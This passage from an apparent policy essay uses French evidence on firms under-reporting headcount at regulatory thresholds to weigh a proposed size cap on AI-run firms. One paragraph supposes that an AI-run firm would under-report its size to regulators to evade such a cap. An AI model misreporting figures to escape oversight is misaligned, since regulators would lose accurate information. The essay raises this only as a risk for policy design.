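In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) counted each firm's workers from its social security records, and the spike of firms at 49 workers disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than their records showed rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on. Some firms still under-reported when they were more than 20 workers over the limit.

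Under-reporting was easy because the number on the tax return usually had no effect on a firm's taxes, so tax inspectors did not check it. Labor inspectors were looking for undeclared workers, and these firms had declared everyone to social security. The labor code used a more complicated count that unions could not work out from public information, so in practice people relied on the declared number. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared workforce reached 50, but it hardly changed when the real workforce did. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a policy brief on the same research, adds that firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others.

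The social security records are better evidence about the spike because firms faced heavy fines for mistakes in them. Under-reporting could also explain some of the other patterns, since leaving out workers makes investment per worker look higher. But under-reporting does not rule out all real effects. Garicano and colleagues got similar estimates from payroll data, and they inferred most of the cost from a lasting shortage of firms above the threshold rather than from the spike.

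If Garicano and colleagues are right, firms obey a threshold by staying small, although they look for other ways to expand, but if Askenazy and colleagues are right, many firms obey only on paper. An AI-run firm would have a stronger reason to under-report than these French companies did, because a cap would forbid growth instead of just making it more expensive. A regulator that relied on firms' own figures might see many firms just under the limit and wrongly conclude that the cap was working, which is another reason to use records from banks and cloud companies instead.

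### What a cap would cost

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor and reduced welfare by 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers and large firms lost, while small firms gained from lower wages. Askenazy and colleagues think the true cost may be smaller, because the high estimates assume that firms obey the law. These estimates don't apply directly to a cap on AI-run firms, but such a cap would also tend to help firms below the limit at the expense of those that could have grown past it.

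The main economic drawback of a cap would be losing the economies of scale that Hadfield and Koh expect when a firm's agents learn from one another's work. Suppose a firm's cost per unit falls by 10 percent each time its output doubles. If a cap held the firm to an eighth of the output it would otherwise have reached, the firm would miss three doublings. Its unit cost would then be 37 percent higher (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37), and customers would pay at least part of the difference.

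Supporters of a cap can reply that much of this learning could happen at the AI developer. A developer whose models ran thousands of small firms could learn from all of them and pass the improvements on to each. This would preserve some of the benefits of scale, but only if the firms agreed to share their data. It would also make the firms more alike and more dependent on one developer, which the cap would not cover.

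Some projects are too large for any AI-run firm under a low cap. An AI-run firm limited to $1 billion could not build a $20 billion chip factory. Human-run firms still could, so the country would lose only any savings from AI management. If AI systems became much better managers than people, that loss would grow, and so would the temptation to appoint a human manager in name only. A high cap would reduce the loss, but it would also let AI-run firms become more powerful before the cap stopped them.

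Countries without a cap could also gain an advantage. In the earlier example, an uncapped foreign firm that reinvested everything would be almost four times the size of its capped American counterpart after twenty years. If its size lowered its costs, it could also take the American firm's customers. The world's AI-controlled capital would then collect in the countries with the weakest limits, and the United States would have given up income without making the largest AI-run firms any smaller.

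A cap might reduce national output only modestly if several capped firms could together produce as much as one large one. That is least likely in industries with strong economies of scale, where foreign competition would also hurt most. If the United States barred foreign firms above the limit from its market, its consumers would lose the cheaper goods. An agreement among the countries with the largest markets and the most computing power would work better, though each would still be tempted to raise its own limit once the others had agreed to theirs.
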